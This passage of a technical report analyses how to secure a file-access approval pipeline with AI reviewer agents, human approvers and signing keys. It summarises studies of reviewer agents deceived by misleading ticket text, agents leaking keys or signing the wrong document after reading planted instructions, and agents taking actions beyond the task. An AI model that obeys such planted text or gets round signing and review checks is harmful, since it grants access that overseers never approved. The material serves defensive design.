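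Anthropic used these results to justify a feature of its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. But the finding fits other evidence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents working under permission rules that users had written took 148 actions beyond what the task required, and users had approved 133 of them.

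Fatigue only partly explains why user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust and prompt users even less often.

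Anthropic's figures also show why independence isn't enough. The automated check missed 116 commands, and human testers caught six of those, so together they missed 110, or 10.4%. Fully independent reviewers with the same miss rates would have missed about 100. The correlation between their misses was therefore low, roughly 0.09, but the testers added very little because they caught so few commands overall.

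Human reviewers were more useful in the study by Yang and colleagues, where they had caught about half of the bugs before the changes were merged. Together with the best agent, they would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone. They were reviewing whole changes to established projects, which is closer to the human approver's job than answering dozens of prompts in a session.

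### The case for AI reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review faster and more cheaply than people can. If agents write code and people review all of it, the review queue limits how much a company can deliver. The paper proposes that an independent agent review each change, and that people step in only when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

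The argument has some support. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' tests cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes per review, so a company could afford to review every change. Anthropic's automated check worked as well late in a session as at the start. Yang and colleagues also found that agents were better than people at catching severe bugs but worse at catching maintainability problems.

Consistency helps less against an attacker. If thousands of companies use the same reviewer, an attacker can obtain it and practise on it, as the rehearsal experiment showed. These reviewers also aren't perfectly consistent. When Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted the approved changes, one tool approved them again in 76% of reruns and the other in 66%.

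The proposal's weakest part is that it relies on the agent to ask for help. An agent that believes a false explanation won't be uncertain, so the cases that most need a person may never reach one. Yang and colleagues would let agents work alone only on narrow changes with minor consequences, and leave the final decision on important changes to an accountable person. A fixed risk threshold could satisfy both positions if ordinary code applies it. In the access pipeline, the code could use the folder's sensitivity label and the number of people who would gain access.

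### Comparing the remedies

Using a **different model** as the reviewer does not reliably help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of programming tasks without review, 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts and 89.7% after a review by Claude Opus 4.7. But when Claude wrote the drafts, no reviewer improved on them. Yang and colleagues also pooled three reviews for each change. When all three came from one model, detection rose by 2.4 points for bugs that people had caught before the change went in and by 4.6 points for bugs found later. When they came from different models, it rose by only 1.2 and 3.8 points.

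**Separating inputs** addresses deception more directly. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the description from the successful attacks and, where that wasn't enough, also removed the commit message and code comments. This restored detection in every case that the misleading text had affected. *Trusting the Tool* cites another study in which isolating code from its comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

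The access pipeline can't hide everything, because the ticket contains the reason for the request. A first review could cover only the file and the employee's selections, and a second could consider the reason. The human approver should also form an opinion before seeing the agent's verdict, since people who see a model's answer first tend to accept it.

**Limiting human review to high-impact changes** reduces the number of decisions people have to make. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a limited budget and shows that more requests can produce a worse outcome, although it doesn't test this on people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's similar advice to send people only the uncertain or higher-impact actions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented but only 3% of individual permission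 requests. They may have disliked some of the plans, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

**Deterministic tests** aren't affected by fatigue or persuasion, but they work only if someone other than the author decides what to test. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of submitting wrong work. When agents learned from an outside check that a request had failed and were allowed one repair, the share of 20-step projects they completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. Naming the failed test helped more than repeating that something was wrong. For the access pipeline, a useful test would list everyone who would gain access under the new file and reject the change if the list included anyone outside the selected group.

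The ratings below are judgements about the access pipeline, based on this evidence.

| Remedy | Deceived reviewer | Careless reviewer | Colluding reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Some help | No help if the human is careless | No help |
| Separate inputs | Strong against misleading explanations | Little help | No help |
| Human review of high-impact changes only | Some help | Strong, if requests become rare | Little help |
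| Deterministic tests | Strong for whatever they cover | Strong for whatever they cover | Limit what the reviewers can approve |

Tests and separate inputs are the best measures to start with here because both take little work for a file with so few fields. Replacing the reviewer agent's model with another supplier's should come last.

### Approvers who collude

The correlation formula doesn't help with collusion. Two approvers who have agreed to let a file through will both approve it, however careful they are with other files.

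Although the access pipeline requires two approvals, an employee who wants the sales reports needs only the human approver to collude. The reviewer agent can't be bribed, but the two people can write a ticket that gives it no reason to object, because it has no independent knowledge of whether the request is justified. This is another reason to follow SLSA and count only human approvals.

SLSA suggests requiring additional or more senior reviewers to reduce the risk, but warns of diminishing returns. Who the reviewers are probably matters more than their number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating roles so that nobody approves work they benefit from. For sensitive folders, the company could have the platform choose the first approver at random, so that the employee can't pick a friend, and require a second approval from the folder's owner. The two approvals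 would have to come from different people, since an owner chosen as the first approver could otherwise fill both roles.

The same paper recommends retrospective audits of human oversight, which can catch problems that reviewers missed or let through. The signed approvals are a good place to start. An auditor could look for an approver who handles an unusual share of one employee's tickets, then ask the folder's owner whether the access granted in those tickets was needed.

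## Stolen and misused signing keys

An auditor who attributes an approval to a person assumes that nobody else could have produced the signature. An attacker can undermine that assumption by copying the private key, getting its rightful holder to sign something, or taking over the program or computer that does the signing. The executor receives a valid signature in all three cases, but they differ in what the attacker can do and what traces the attack leaves.

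| | Copied key | Deceived holder | Compromised signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can forge | Anything the executor accepts from that key | Only what the holder, and the code around it, will agree to sign | Anything the signer could sign, along with its stated reasons |
| For how long | Until the executor stops accepting the key | As long as the attacker can reach the holder | Until someone rebuilds the signer, since a new key would fall to the attacker too |
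| Evidence left | Signatures that don't appear in the holder's log | A log entry for each signature and, if the platform kept it, the misleading text | Records stored elsewhere; the signer's own log may be false |

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) counts an attacker's ability to get arbitrary files signed as a key compromise, because a system that receives the files can't tell whether the attacker has the key. The paper cites a 2008 break-in at the Linux distributor Red Hat. The attacker got several malicious versions of the remote-login software OpenSSH signed with Red Hat's key, although Red Hat believed that custom hardware had kept the key from being copied.

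Recovery depends on whether the attacker copied the key or deceived its holder. A copied key keeps working after the attacker has lost all access to the company's network. A deceived holder stops producing bad signatures once the misleading input stops, although the signatures already made remain valid.

### Profile of a key thief

In the access pipeline, the human approver's key is probably the most attractive one to copy, because it may be on an ordinary laptop.

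| Field | Holder of the human approver's copied key |
|---|---|
| Goal | Read access to the sales reports for a group that has no need of them |
| Starting access | A copy of the private key and a way to send approvals to the release service |
| Capabilities | Can sign any file as the human approver, at any time |
| Limits | Can't sign for the reviewer agent; can't change the policy or the key list; can't get public access past the policy check |
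| Evidence left | A forged approval with no matching entry in the approver's signing log |
| What would stop it | Hardware that never releases the key; a second human approver; an alert for approvals missing from the log |

A thief who steals the human reviewer's signing key still needs the other reviewer's approval to get a file applied, but can forge the human's approval and so remove one of the two reviews. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers each missed 20% of bad files, so 4% got past both. If the human's approval is forged, 20% get through.

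### A compromised validator

The four-agent experiment by Safin and colleagues is an example of a compromised signer. They replaced the validator, the agent that approves or rejects each action, with a routine that held the signing secret and forged approvals. Every unsafe task went ahead without authorisation checks, and also with only the token check on. None went ahead with both the token and policy checks on, so the protection came from the policy check.

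The researchers ran the main test with three random seeds (starting values for the model's random choices) and got identical results. This adds little confidence, because the forging routine never calls a language model and both checks are ordinary code. They used only one seed when they compared the two checks separately. They also wrote the tasks and both policies they tested, so it is unsurprising that the handwritten policy agreed with their labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a compromised review doesn't have to lead to a harmful action, but it doesn't estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

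Tokens are meant to stop attackers who don't have the secret. A token should prevent forgery, tie an approval to one task and block its reuse, but Safin and colleagues left testing this against such attackers to future work. Their result is therefore not a reason to drop signatures.

In a second attack, the validator was genuine and a retrieved document falsely claimed that the task already had approval. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, even with the authorisation checks off. However, the claim caused it to reject about half of the safe ones (49.1% with the checks on). An extra agent that removed such claims reduced these false rejections to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the authorisation checks stopped all of them. The false claims were conspicuous, and subtler ones might have misled the validator more often.

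A policy check limits the damage from a stolen key only if its rules forbid what the thief wants to do. In the access pipeline, a thief with both approval keys could still give the wrong team inside the company access to the sales reports, unless the policy listed the groups that may read each folder.

### Hardware key storage

If a private key is in a file or a program's memory, an agent with access to that location can leak it. A hardware keystore, such as a smart card or a Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a security chip found in many computers), generates the key internally and returns only signatures. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) tests how much this helps when an agent can ask the hardware to sign.

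In one test, agents read material containing planted instructions before signing a document. All three models used tend to follow such instructions. When the signing key was in an ordinary file, the agents disclosed it in 8 of 36 attempts. When it was in a hardware keystore, there was no file to disclose, but the agents still had the wrong document signed in 18 of 108 attempts. The keystore prevented the key from being copied but not from being misused, because it accepted any request that came through a valid session.

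Sambrook and Sovio then added three kinds of check:

- **A digest fixed in advance.** Before the agent reads anything, the operator registers the digest of the document to be signed, and ordinary code refuses to sign anything else. With this check and the hardware, none of the 144 attacks succeeded.
- **Human confirmation.** If nobody can name the document in advance, a person has to confirm the request. In tests with two models, successful attacks fell from 86.7% and 100% to zero.
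- **A second model as judge.** The judge compares the user's request with details of the signing call, such as the file name. It blocked all 60 substitutions in which the file had an unrelated name, but none of 60 in which the name was a plausible variant of the expected one.

No person took part in those attack tests, so the result for human confirmation doesn't show how well people judge requests. Each request timed out, which counted as a refusal. The gate clearly holds requests back, but a tired approver might let one through, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with a dangerous command.

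A fixed digest works best when someone has already approved the exact content. In the access pipeline, the platform could register the digest of the proposer's file before the reviewer agent starts work. The program that holds the reviewer's key would then sign only that file. A misleading ticket could still lead the reviewer to approve the registered file, but it could not get a different file signed.

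The study excluded attackers who control the operating system or have physical access to the device. Its attack tests ran on a software emulator, and the researchers separately confirmed that their system works with a real TPM. They also warn against making the same key available by a second route. If developer tools on the agent's computer can reach the keystore directly, an agent that can run commands there can obtain signatures without passing the checks.

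### Short-lived keys and sessions

A thief may be able to use a stolen signing key for as long as it stays valid, which can be years. To shorten that period, a signer can create a new key pair for each task, prove its identity to an issuing service, and receive a certificate that names the signer and expires within minutes. A stolen copy of the private key then soon becomes useless for new signatures. However, the issuing service and the signer's login become more valuable targets. The verifier also needs a reliable record of when the signature was made, since an approval may have to remain valid after its certificate expires.

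Sambrook and Sovio keep a long-lived key in hardware and limit access to it with a session token. They bind the token to the agent's identity, the actions it may request and the user's original instruction. In their tests, the token expired after 300 seconds and allowed at most 15 signatures. They tried to reuse an old session, alter a token, change the recorded instruction and exceed the signature limit, 20 times each, and all 80 attempts failed.

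Even with these limits, an agent misled during a valid session could obtain up to 15 unwanted signatures if no other check intervened. The access pipeline could set a much lower limit, because the reviewer agent needs only one signature per ticket.

### Separate roles and offline keys

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) so that software updates could survive the theft of some keys. It divides trust among four roles, each with its own keys.

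| Role | What its signature confirms | Recommended keys | What a thief gains from this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys belong to each role | Several, very well protected and rarely used | Full control, by naming new keys for every role |
| Targets | Which files are available, and their digests | Several, since each new release needs a signature | No immediate way to deliver a malicious file |
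| Release | Which signed lists belong together | Usually one | No immediate way to deliver a malicious file |
| Timestamp | Which release list is the latest | One, used automatically | The ability to hide new updates for a while |

An attacker without the root keys needs the targets, release and timestamp keys to deliver malicious software. Many projects would let a server sign automatically for the release and timestamp roles, so Samuel and colleagues don't treat those roles as major obstacles. Most of the protection then depends on the targets keys.

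The root keys, which sign the list of trusted keys, should be kept offline, on a device with no network connection. The Update Framework's *Security*, the project's summary of its principles, states that a key used online or automatically should pose no immediate risk if somebody steals it. In the access pipeline, the reviewer agent and the release service have to sign automatically, but the root keys don't, so they can stay offline.

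TUF also lets a role delegate part of its authority. In a prototype for Python's public package collection, each developer's key was valid only for that developer's own libraries. The access pipeline could likewise restrict each human approver's key to particular folders, so a key stolen from the marketing department couldn't approve access to the sales reports.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

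A threshold is the number of separate signatures required before an artifact is accepted. With a 2-of-3 threshold, any two of three keys are enough. Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key in a given year and that the thefts are independent. The attacker succeeds by stealing exactly two keys or all three:

```
P(at least 2 of 3) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³
                   = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³
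                   = 0.725%
```

Now add a 2% chance of a shared failure that exposes all three keys, such as a break-in at a backup service that holds copies of them:

```
P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 2.7%
```

The shared failure accounts for almost three-quarters of the total. The next table compares other thresholds and also gives the chance that too few holders are available to sign, assuming each is independently absent 5% of the time.

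| Signatures required | Theft risk, independent | Theft risk with 2% shared failure | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 2.7% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three signatures lowers the theft risk only from 2.7% to 2.0%, but makes it much more likely that legitimate work will have to wait. Storing the keys separately would help more. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key. They recommend keeping the keys on separate systems with different passwords, and generating them with different software so that one faulty program can't weaken them all.

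An attacker can also collect keys one by one over time. If nobody notices the thefts or replaces the keys for three years, each key's risk of theft rises from 5% to 14.3%, and the risk that at least two of the three are stolen rises to 5.5%, even without a shared failure. Replacing all the keys every year keeps the three-year risk at about 2.2%, because a key stolen in one year can't be combined with one stolen in the next.

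All these inputs are illustrative. Samuel and colleagues say the probability of a key compromise is hard to determine, so a team should use the calculation to compare designs, not to predict thefts.

The access pipeline requires one signature from each of two roles, so, as with a 2-of-2 scheme, work stops if the human approver is away. For sensitive folders, the company could require signatures from the reviewer agent and two of three human approvers.

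### What each key is worth

With in-toto, a project owner signs a plan of the production steps, and each participant signs a record of their own step. Torres-Arias and colleagues worked out what a thief would gain from stealing each kind of key. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in the access pipeline.

| Stolen keys | What the attacker gains | In the access pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a step's threshold | Nothing | One of two human approvers' keys, if the rule requires both |
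| Keys for a step that only checks something | Can claim that a check took place | The reviewer agent's key |
| Keys for a step that should delete files | Can leave harmful files in the product | No equivalent |
| Keys for a step that creates or changes files | Can insert a harmful file, within the limits of the plan | The release service's key, but the approvals fix the file's digest |
| The project owner's keys | Can replace the whole plan | The keys that vouch for the trusted key list |

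The researchers also examined 30 supply-chain attacks from 2010 to 2019. Seven involved a compromised key, including one where they only assumed the key was compromised. They judged whether three existing uses of in-toto would have detected those seven attacks. The one at the monitoring company Datadog would have detected all seven, one for rebuilding packages for the Linux distribution Debian would have detected four, and a cloud deployment that used no thresholds would have detected two.

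These are the designers' own judgements about past attacks, not test results, but they support using thresholds, which explain much of the difference. The other 23 attacks involved no stolen key, so protecting keys would have done little against most of the incidents on the list.

### Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Investigators linked the group to China. It had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to make login tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted as genuine. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Several controls had failed:

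- **Retirement:** Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed the removal. The key still worked two years later.
- **Scope:** The key should have been valid only for consumer accounts. A separate flaw made the service accept it for organisations' email as well.
- **Detection:** Microsoft didn't notice the theft. The US State Department did, through an alert it had written for a log that came only with a more expensive licence.
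- **Explanation:** Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. Nine months after the discovery, it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

According to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, the board was also concerned that Microsoft didn't replace its consumer signing keys automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had since moved the signing keys for its consumer and business login systems into hardware, with automatic rotation. By November 2025, it had also moved about 95% of the virtual machines that sign for the business system to a better-protected environment, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. Both accounts of these changes come from Microsoft itself.

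The forged tokens had valid signatures, but Microsoft's login system had never issued them. The access pipeline can detect a copied key by checking for the same discrepancy. A monitoring program would compare every approval the executor receives with the signer's log and raise an alarm if the log has no matching entry. This works only if the signer records every signature and the thief can't add entries to the log.

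### Revocation, rotation and recovery

Revocation withdraws trust from a key, while rotation replaces keys on a schedule. Samuel and colleagues distinguish explicit revocation, in which a trusted party announces that a key is no longer valid, from implicit revocation, in which trust ends automatically, for example on a set date. Expiry limits the damage from thefts that nobody has noticed. An explicit announcement ends trust sooner, but only if the executor receives it, so the executor should stop applying changes when its copy of the key list is out of date.

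Suppose the company discovers that somebody has copied the reviewer agent's key. Removing it from the list blocks new forgeries but doesn't undo any access already granted. A fuller recovery has five steps:

1. The company removes the key and confirms that the executor has the new list.
2. It estimates the earliest date on which the theft could have happened. If it can't, as in Microsoft's case, it has to go back to the day the key was created.
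3. It compares every approval since then with the signer's log and with the time at which the executor received it. A date inside the approval proves nothing, because a thief can write any date before signing.
4. It asks the folder owners about access that rests on doubtful approvals and withdraws whatever they can't justify.
5. It finds out how the theft happened, rebuilds the signer if necessary and creates a new key.

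The new public key has to reach the executor by a route that doesn't depend on the old key. After a break-in at its signing server in 2008, the Linux distribution Fedora sent users its new key in a package signed with the old one. Anyone who had stolen the old key could have sent them a false replacement the same way.

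## Tampering and replay between steps

An attacker without a signing key can still do damage by controlling the route that files and approvals take. In the access pipeline, a message queue might carry the proposer's file to the reviewers, a cache might hold the executor's copy of the policy, and a web page might show the human approver what they are about to sign. Someone who controls one of these can choose which file or approval arrives, and when, even though they can't forge an approval.

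| Field | Party who controls a relay, queue, cache, store or display |
|---|---|
| Goal | Restore the marketing group's access to the sales reports after the company has withdrawn it |
| Starting access | Control of one component that stores, forwards or displays artifacts |
| Capabilities | Can read, change, swap, delay, withhold and resend whatever passes through that component; can keep copies of old bundles |
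| Limits | Holds no approval or release key; can't change the policy or the key list at their source; can't get public access past the policy check |
| Evidence left | A digest that doesn't match, a repeated bundle or a missing message; perhaps nothing if only the display was false |
| What would stop it | Digest checks at every step; approvals that name one ticket and one version; expiry dates; a separate display for signing |

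### Altered files, moved tags and poisoned caches

The digest in the approvals reveals any change to the configuration file after review, but this protects the pipeline only if code acts on the mismatch. OSV's *GHSA-mhg6-2q2v-9h2c* (2026) describes a Ruby verifier for Sigstore, a software-signing project, that detected a wrong digest in one function but still reported success to the program that called it. A team can test for this error by sending the executor a bundle with one changed character.

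A tag is a movable name, such as "approved", that points to a file. If the reviewers approve the tag, an attacker who controls the file store can point it at another file afterwards. The platform should look up the tag once, before review, and use the file's digest from then on.

A cache keeps copies of files so that programs don't have to fetch them again, and an attacker poisons it by inserting a false copy. The executor can detect a false copy of the file by recomputing its digest. It doesn't have the current policy's digest in advance, so it has to check the policy's signature, version and expiry date instead. It must also apply the same bytes it checked, because a second request to the cache could return different bytes.

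### Replay, rollback, freeze and mix-and-match

Replayed files are harder to detect than altered ones because their contents are genuine. Suppose version 41 of the configuration file gave the marketing group access in March, and version 42 removed it in April. In May, an attacker resends the March bundle. Both approvals are genuine, the digest matches, and the policy allows read access for an internal group, so the executor would restore the old access and undo every other change made since March.

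This attack is a replay because it reuses an old message, and a rollback because it replaces a newer version with an older one. The Update Framework describes two related attacks on software updates. In a freeze attack, the recipient keeps getting files it has already seen and never learns about new ones. In a mix-and-match attack, the recipient gets a combination of files that never existed together.

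| Manipulation | In the access pipeline | Field or check that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a file after review | The queue replaces "finance" with "all staff" | Digest of the file in each approval |
| Moving a tag | "Approved" points to a different file | Digest in place of the tag |
| Poisoning a cache | The executor receives a false policy | Signature, version and expiry date |
| Using an approval elsewhere | An approval for the test account counts for the live one | Context: the approval names the ticket, account and action |
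| Replay | The executor receives the March bundle again | Single-use number that the executor records |
| Rollback | Version 41 replaces version 42 | Signed version number that has to increase |
| Freeze | The executor keeps an old key list that includes a stolen key | Expiry date on the list |
| Mix-and-match | The executor combines the current policy with an old key list | Signed list of the versions that belong together |

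A single-use number works only if the executor stores it. The executor has to record the number and apply the change as one operation, because otherwise two copies of the same approval that arrive together could both pass. If approvals expire, the executor can delete the numbers of expired ones.

If proposer files from two overlapping tickets both start from version 42, applying one and then the other would silently delete the first file's new entry. Each approval should therefore include the digest of the version it replaces. The second file then fails and needs a new review, but no entry is lost. The version number also has to be part of the signed data. Otherwise, an attacker could raise it so far that every later update looked old, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack.

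Expiry dates limit how long a freeze can go unnoticed, but they can't ensure that a new file arrives. Under The Update Framework, an attacker who controls the responses may still block updates, but the recipient must be able to recognise the problem. Shorter expiry periods reveal a freeze sooner, but a one-day approval issued on a Friday would expire over the weekend.

### How in-toto connects the steps

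The executor's rule has a gap that none of these fields closes. If the attacker changes the file before the reviewers see it, they approve the changed file and every digest matches. The in-toto framework that Torres-Arias and colleagues built closes the gap by recording what went into and came out of each step:

1. The project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, the number of signatures required, the rules for files and an expiry date.
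2. Whoever performs a step signs a record called a link. It contains the digests of the input and output files, the command and its result.
3. Rules in the layout state which files a step may create, change or delete. A MATCH rule connects two steps by comparing a file in one link with the same file in the other. It fails if the file is missing or the digests differ.
4. The final recipient checks the layout's signature and expiry date, discards links with invalid signatures and confirms that each step still has enough of them.
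5. The recipient applies the rules, then runs any extra inspections that the layout specifies, such as unpacking an archive to examine its contents. It applies the rules again afterwards, because an inspection can create new files.

A layout for the access pipeline could look like this, with the executor as the final recipient:

| Step | Who signs the link | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the ticket | Ticket system | None | Ticket |
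| Propose | Platform | Ticket from the first step | Configuration file |
| Review | Reviewer agent's signing program | Ticket; file from "Propose" | None |
| Approve | Human approver | Ticket; file from "Propose" | None |
| Release | Release service | File from "Propose" | Bundle |

If the queue changes the file on its way to the reviewers, the digest of the "Review" input won't match the digest of the "Propose" output, so the executor now refuses a file that it would previously have accepted.

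Torres-Arias and colleagues set five security goals:

- **Layout integrity:** Every step takes place in the specified order, and nobody adds or removes one.
- **Artifact flow integrity:** Files don't change between steps.
- **Step authentication:** Only the intended parties can perform a step.
- **Implementation transparency:** A project can adopt the framework without changing how it works.
- **Graceful degradation:** The theft of some keys doesn't remove all protection.

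The in-toto paper concludes that in-toto would have stopped 25 to 30 of the 30 historical attacks studied (83% to 100%), depending on the deployment. The estimate counts every attack that didn't involve a stolen key as stopped, which assumes that users have the right layout, run the verification and respect the result. The researchers expect some users to ignore a failure on a test machine.

The overhead at Datadog was modest. Verification added less than 0.6 seconds to each installation, and in-toto's records took up about 19% of the package repository.

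Mistakes in a layout can weaken the protection. The researchers recommend ending each step's rules with one that forbids every file not already covered, so nobody can add an extra file. Even a correct layout can behave differently in different software. According to GitLab's *GHSA-pmwq-pjrm-6p5r* (2026), in-toto's Go and Python versions used different symbols for "not" in file patterns, so a team should test its layout with the version the executor runs.

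### The 2023 audit

Verifying a chain only at the end doesn't protect anyone who uses a file earlier in it. This was the most severe problem reported in X41 D-Sec's *Security Audit of in-toto* (2023). Only the final recipient could verify the chain, so an attacker could replace a build script or a set of tests in transit, and the person or program performing the next step would run the attacker's code without checking the previous step.

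That code might then take over the participant's computer, giving an attacker who started without a key control of a signer. It could falsify the participant's link so that the final check found nothing wrong.

The in-toto developers reply in *Security Audit '23* (2023) that they had known about this pattern for years. They argue that users can avoid all the security problems in the audit by using in-toto correctly or understanding its scope. Their preferred remedy is to keep link creation strictly separate from any work on untrusted files, which requires no change to the specification. They also added tools and clarified the documentation.

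Separation keeps the record accurate, so the final check can still detect the replaced script. It doesn't stop the script from running, so a participant who wants to protect their own computer also has to verify files when they arrive.

The audit produced seven less severe findings, some of which concern replay. An attacker could reuse an older layout that hadn't expired, or reuse links from an earlier version because nothing tied them to one layout. The developers consider layout replay outside in-toto's scope and recommend combining it with The Update Framework, as Datadog does. To prevent link replay, they suggest never reusing step names. In the access pipeline, each step's name could include the ticket number.

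### An agent that reads before anyone checks

The audit's finding matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because malicious text can compromise an agent that merely reads it, while a malicious script has to run before it can compromise a build server.

For example, the queue might add a sentence to the ticket before the reviewer agent reads it. With the layout above, the executor would find that the reviewer's ticket differed from the original and refuse the file. But by then the reviewer might have stored a false rule in its notes or sent information to a tool, and refusing the file wouldn't undo either.

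Ordinary code should therefore verify every artifact before it enters an agent's context. It would check the ticket against the ticket system's signature and the file against the platform's record, then give the agent exactly the bytes it checked. The agent shouldn't be responsible for starting the check, because a misled agent could skip it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, code that verified requirement lists on arrival stopped every unsafe commit caused by alteration in transit.

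Verification doesn't help if the employee wrote the malicious sentence or if the agent looks up an unsigned web page, so the agent's tools and permissions still need limits.

### Signed tool manifests and a transparency log

Two designs from 2026 place checks directly before an agent's action. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools. MCP doesn't require anyone to authenticate a call or check that it is fresh.

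Their system records each call in a manifest, which lists the user's request, the tool, its permitted scope and the time. Code writes the manifest in a standard format, so differences in spacing or field order don't change its digest. The code then checks the policy and the time, and the system signs the digest with a hardware-protected key. The system verifies the signature before the tool runs and adds the accepted manifest to a transparency log.

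A transparency log is a record that people can add to but can't alter without detection. The log in this design is a Merkle tree, in which code hashes the entries, combines the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Proving that an entry is in a log of 50,000 requires about 16 digests (log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6), not the whole log. The log exposes later changes to the record, provided that someone outside the system has kept an earlier root, but it doesn't block harmful calls.

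The researchers removed one component at a time to see what each contributes:

| Version | Invalid manifests accepted | Replays detected | Audit records complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| No signatures | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| No freshness check | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| No transparency log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| No standard format | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

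The pattern is plausible. Replay detection drops without a freshness check, which fits the March bundle, whose signatures are still valid in May. The exact figures deserve less confidence. Signature and freshness checks apply fixed rules, so it is unclear why the full system accepted any invalid manifests. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, partly because key revocations spread slowly. The paper's settings table also still has placeholders for the signature scheme and the number of runs.

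Jamshidi and colleagues put the risk of replay at no more than ε/T, where ε is the uncertainty in timing and T is how long a manifest stays valid. This limit falls as T grows, even though a longer period gives an attacker more time to resend a manifest that is still valid. The formula therefore can't cover replays within the valid period, and preventing those requires a single-use number.

Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. In four simulated applications, including healthcare and finance, it averaged 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds, and the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of manipulated requests.

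### CONTINUITY's chained envelopes

A signed manifest protects one tool call, but a component may have changed the request before anyone created the manifest. Zheng and Yang designed CONTINUITY to follow a request all the way to its effect:

1. A trusted authority signs a grant that limits what the task may do.
2. The first component signs an envelope containing the proposed action and its context.
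3. Each later component signs a new envelope and a receipt, which contains the digests of the old and new envelopes and lists the fields that changed.
4. A verifier recomputes the changes and rejects any that the component had no permission to make. A permitted change also needs independent evidence. For example, a trusted directory has to sign a statement that a merchant's alias belongs to a particular account.
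5. The verifier issues a single-use permit for the exact final action, with an expiry time.
6. The component that performs the action checks the permit again, along with the current policy and any withdrawn permissions.

Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in four settings, including payments and email, with 20 variations of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attacks.

| Configuration | Attacks that took effect |
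|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 100% |
| Policy check early in the path | 96.9% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Early policy check and final permit | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

The configuration with both an early policy check and a final permit still failed often because nothing connected the two. A component could change the approved action, and the permit would then cover the changed version. CONTINUITY completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further approval. Removing replay protection let faults succeed again in eight of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, and an unchecked route to the tool let them succeed again in 24.

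The number of attacks makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The success rates match the share of the 128 combinations that each configuration failed to stop (84 of 128 is 65.6%), so the 20 variations did not affect the rates. Zheng and Yang, who work at the company behind CONTINUITY, wrote both the faults and the defences and did not run a language model. They present the result as a test of whether the software follows its own rules, not as an estimate of real attack rates.

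| | Signed manifests | CONTINUITY |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | One tool call | The path from the grant to the action |
| Main defence against replay | Time limit | Single-use permit with an expiry time |
| Changes before the final signature | Finds only those that break a policy rule | Checks every change against the previous envelope |
| Evidence afterwards | Transparency log | Signed receipts for each step and the outcome |
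| Measured time | Up to 9.4 ms for verification | Median of 4.21 ms for verification and 7.17 ms for the whole path |

CONTINUITY's records grew from 8.1 KiB for one step to 49.4 KiB for 20 steps. Its timings exclude the network, the language model and permanent storage. Neither design would noticeably delay an access request that has to wait for a person anyway.

Because the access pipeline forbids any change to the file after review, it doesn't need all of CONTINUITY, but it could adopt the single-use permit and the last-minute policy check. A transparency log of approvals would also make it harder for someone who controls the log's storage to remove traces of an attack.

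### The Bybit theft and the signer's display

A complete chain of signatures can still begin with a signer whose screen showed false information. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in the cryptocurrency Ether from the exchange Bybit, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Bybit used a multi-signature wallet, which requires several people to approve a transfer. Its staff approved transfers through a web interface from another company, Safe{Wallet}.

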